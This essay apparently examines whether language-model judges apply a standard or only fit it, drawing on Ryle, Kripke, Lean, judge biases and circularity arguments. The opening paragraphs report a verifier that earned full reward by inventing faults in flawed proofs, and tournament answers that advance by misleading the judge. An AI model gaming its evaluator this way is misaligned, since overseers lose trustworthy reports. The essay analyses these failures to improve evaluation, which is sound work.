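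Selecting answers can exploit a judge's mistakes even without any training. Song and colleagues held tournaments in which a judge compared answers in pairs and the winners advanced. They found that the improvement generally shrank from round to round. They explain that the judge is wrong about more of the remaining answers in later rounds, because bad answers are eliminated unless they mislead the judge.

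When training their verifier, Shao and colleagues at first rewarded it only for matching the experts' scores. They noticed that it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults, so they added a second judge to check the faults it reported. The average rating of the verifier's explanations then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second judge gave those ratings.

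Song and colleagues found that answers that passed several kinds of check were usually better than answers that passed only one. Retraining the judge on the latest answers also helps, because it can learn to recognize new tricks as they appear, provided those answers are labeled correctly. In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training, the labels came entirely from repeated checks by the verifier and its second judge, and the team found that these labels agreed well with experts' verdicts. But if both judges always missed the same kind of gap, they would label proofs containing it as perfect, and the next verifier would learn to accept them. Checking each proof 64 times would not reveal the problem, so a mathematician would have to read some of the proofs that had passed.

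## Whether a machine judge applies a standard or only fits it

A model trained on experts' scores may agree with the experts on nearly every proof or essay without judging the work by their standard. It might have evaluative competence, or it might be like the diner who chose sauces by the colour of the bowl, or like Ryle's clock, which satisfies a standard without applying it.

### Calculators and the demand for understanding

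A pocket calculator can mark a pupil's sums if somebody types them in and compares the results. Löwenstein grants that it is able to calculate but denies that it knows how to, because no understanding of calculating guides it. He would say the same of a calculator that worked out every product twice and showed an error message if the results differed. Such a calculator would catch some faults without learning from them.

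The obvious reply is that a judge only needs to give reliable verdicts. A shopkeeper checking an invoice needs the right total, whether or not her calculator understands addition. Anti-intellectualists should find this reply attractive, since they think know-how rests on ability. Carter and Czarnecki describe a popular objection to anti-intellectualism, which uses cases of people who reliably succeed at something but don't seem to know how to do it.

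However, a condition that demands more than reliability and is strict enough to exclude calculators may also exclude small children. Carter's later account of know-how requires a person to grasp the mechanism by which she acts, and Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, argues that Carter has not shown how less sophisticated agents could meet this requirement.

Löwenstein is willing to speak of grades of know-how instead. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal knowledge", which is roughly reliable true belief, from "reflective knowledge", which includes some understanding of why one's beliefs deserve trust. Jeremy Fantl has proposed similar grades for know-how, and a calculator would have one of the lowest. Löwenstein thinks the choice between these ways of talking is mainly terminological. That seems right about calculators, because engineers know how a calculator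 will treat a sum that nobody has typed into it. When a judge is less predictable, people have a practical reason to ask what its verdicts depend on.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician writes the proof in a formal language, and its small core program, the kernel, tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The author's reputation and confident tone do not affect the result.

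Lean is in the same position as the calculator under Löwenstein's test. But the standard for a formal proof is only the rules that the kernel enforces, so a kernel without bugs will never accept a bad proof, however unfamiliar the subject. The distinction between satisfying the standard and applying it therefore matters very little to the mathematicians who rely on Lean.

The difference between applying a standard and only fitting it matters more once mathematicians ask about anything other than whether a proof is valid. In Lean, a program that checks proofs, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct under this convention, but a mathematician who has forgotten the convention may prove something other than what she meant to. She also has to decide for herself whether the theorem is interesting and whether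 the proof could be clearer.

### Order, length and wording

No fixed rules determine how good an essay is, and a model's agreement with human markers can be weak evidence that it judges essays well. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 models on other judging tasks, mostly detecting harmful or otherwise undesirable text, and found that many agreed closely with human labels. But one person had labelled all 534 examples, so a model could have scored well by matching that person's labelling habits.

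Better evidence comes from changing something that should not affect the verdict. Romanchuk and Bondar's *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that model judges were biased by an answer's position, favoured long answers and tended to prefer their own. The models they studied are now old, but the same checks work on new ones.

Suppose a judge can tell which of two essays is better in 60% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 40%. If the better essay comes first half the time, the judge chooses correctly in 80% of pairs. If a teacher reverses the order of every pair, the judge's accuracy is still 80%, but its choice changes in the 40% of pairs it decided by position. The teacher can't identify those pairs from the accuracy score, but can find them by comparing the judge's choices in both orders and then count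 them as ties.

Length is harder to test because long essays are often better. A fair test would be to pad an essay with sentences that repeat earlier points and see whether the mark goes up.

Human judges probably share all three biases to some degree. An examiner who has just read three dreadful essays may be too kind to the fourth, or may take an essay's length as evidence of hard work. The circus creators who overestimated their own acts showed something like self-preference, but they knew which acts were theirs. A model might favour its own essay without any sign of who wrote it, because the habits that led it to choose certain phrases also lead it to rate them highly. Hiding the author's name would therefore help with the creators' bias but not with the model's.

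The wording of the instructions should not matter much either. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) notes that models can complete a sentence about a fact correctly and then fail on a paraphrase of it, and asks whether a model must get every paraphrase right to count as knowing the fact. Requiring that of a judge would be too strict, since people also stumble over odd phrasing. Still, Biskupski and Kleber found that the best kind of prompt depended heavily on the model. If a small change in the prompt turns a good mark into a bad one, at least one of the marks depended on something other than the essay's quality.

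### Unfamiliar work

A judge can pass all of these tests and still be using the wrong standard. A program that gave high marks to essays with many semicolons would give the same mark regardless of the order or the instructions, and padding without semicolons wouldn't change it. If good writers in a certain school happened to like semicolons, the program's marks might also agree with the teachers'. Somebody would have to give it good essays without semicolons to expose the fault.

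Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke to such cases. In Kripke's example, a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past sums fit the rule for "plus", but they also fit a rule called "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When she says that 68 and 57 make 125, her past sums can't show that she was following plus rather than quus, and no finite record of correct answers can show which rule someone has learned.

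Barman and colleagues illustrate the point with models trained to add. They were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, although the rule for adding is the same. Various changes to the training shifted the length at which accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse.

Kripke's argument applies to people too, so it can't show that machines in particular fail to follow rules. He answered that a community settles which answers are right through its practice of correcting people. Barman and colleagues point out that other speakers keep correcting a person, while a benchmark is only a fixed record of past judgments. This suggests that teachers who use a model to mark essays should keep testing it on new kinds of work, such as an argument written as a dialogue, and should give the same work to human examiners, who may also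 mark it badly. If the model fails where the examiners succeed, it was probably relying on features that are common in good essays but don't make them good.

### Second thoughts and reasons

Ryle's performer also corrects mistakes. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve it and sometimes make it worse. That finding is dated, since DeepSeek's prover has improved its proofs by checking and revising them. But willingness to change a verdict doesn't show that a judge applies a standard, because the judge might give way to anyone who complains. A better test would give the judge a good reason to change one mark and a bad reason to change another, and a judge that applies a standard should change only the first.

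One can also test whether a verdict depends on the reasons the judge gives. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models try to make programs run faster and explain why their changes would work. Only 41% of the explanations were right, but about 72% of the changes succeeded. In one case, the model said its change would make the processor fetch data from slower memory less often. The change sped up the program, but for a different reason. On a second task, choosing settings for training another model, 90% of the explanations were right but only 60% of the changes worked.

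Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires good explanations and successful actions based on those explanations. The second result doesn't count against using a model as a judge, since a doctor can diagnose a disease she cannot treat. The first is more worrying. Ryle's sailor boy couldn't explain his verdicts on knots either, but he didn't give false explanations. A pupil who receives a correct mark with the wrong reason may spend a week fixing the wrong paragraph. A teacher could check for this by revising the essay as the comment recommends and having the model mark the new version. If the mark doesn't rise, the fault named in the comment probably wasn't what had lowered it.

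### Whether language models have know-how

Some philosophers think that no such test could show that a model follows a standard. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models conform to rules without following them. When a person makes a claim, others may challenge it, and she has to defend it or take it back. Children learn to speak by becoming answerable in this way. On Sambrotta's view, models learn only which words tend to go together, even after further training on human feedback, so they simulate the practice without taking part in it.

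The philosopher Gubelmann holds the opposite view, that training on human feedback does bring models into some practices governed by norms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that people use models as tools within those practices, and that taking part in them would require experience and accountability.

Accountability matters when a pupil appeals against a mark, because a school can question a teacher's decision but cannot hold a model responsible. It is less clear that judging well requires accountability. An anonymous reader whom nobody can challenge may still tell a good essay from a bad one. Sambrotta could answer that the reader learned to do this among people who did challenge her. Even if people do learn to judge this way, a model might learn differently.

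*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single inner state explains all the behaviour the rule covers. On this view, whether a machine judge applies a standard would be partly an empirical question. If researchers found one component that lowered the mark of every essay with a contradictory argument, whatever its topic, the model would have something much closer to a standard than a large set of separate associations.

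*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Ryle to credit models with "intellectual powers", because reasoning, planning and correcting matter more than any hidden inner process. It leaves open whether the models are like a child reciting the multiplication table. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that models trained only to continue text reach valid conclusions as a by-product of producing plausible wording. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a valid conclusion from such a model as proof of reasoning, but it does not directly apply to judges that developers have gone on to reward for correct verdicts.

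### Whether a model's verdict on a model is circular

Romanchuk and Bondar raise a different objection, which would apply even to a very good model. They are concerned with systems in which a language model calls on tools, some of which contain other language models. On their view, a claim gains support only from new observations or from rules of inference that people have independently validated. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

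1. The system treats statements by its main model and results from its tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's result as an observation, whatever kind of tool it is.
3. Statements by models can affect whether the system treats a claim as established.
4. So if the main model makes a claim and a second model endorses it, the system counts the endorsement as an observation in the claim's favour.
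5. The claim has then gained its status from another statement of the same kind, although nobody has observed anything new.

They conclude that the support is circular, that a better second model would not help, and that using models as judges is unsound in such systems. They offer this as a logical result and report no experiments.

The argument does identify a real fault. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, a model suggests pneumonia and a course of amoxicillin with a confidence of 0.65, and the system files this as an observation. Whoever or whatever reads the file next cannot tell that it was a guess. But the remedy is to label it as a guess, and Romanchuk and Bondar accept that their argument would not apply to a system that kept such labels.

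The fifth step does not establish circularity. Support is circular when a claim rests on itself, but here the claim rests on a different statement of the same type. A referee and the colleague whose proof is under review also offer opinions of the same type, yet the referee's report isn't circular. The verdict seems worthless only because, under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, a judge who spots a mistake without observing anything new adds no support.

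A better judge can help a great deal, provided that it makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a second model accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 87% of the accepted answers are right. If the second model shares the first one's misconceptions and accepts 90% of the wrong answers too, 60% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before judging, so its approval is no evidence that an answer is right.

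Many machine judges also have evidence from outside the model. Romanchuk and Bondar exempt tools that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, and tools that compute from observations by fixed rules. A proof checker would also be exempt, because mathematicians have independently validated its rules. A model that runs a program on test cases, or compares an answer with an expert's reference, does not rely on its own judgment alone.

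People also review their own work, sometimes usefully. A bookkeeper who adds a column twice may catch an arithmetic slip, but not a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the tax rules.

Circularity is a more serious problem when developers want to evaluate a judge, because its own verdicts cannot reveal its mistakes and another model may make the same ones. A teacher who wants a model to mark two hundred essays could choose thirty at random and mark them herself before she looks at the model's marks. Choosing at random keeps the sample from being filled with essays the model marked highly.
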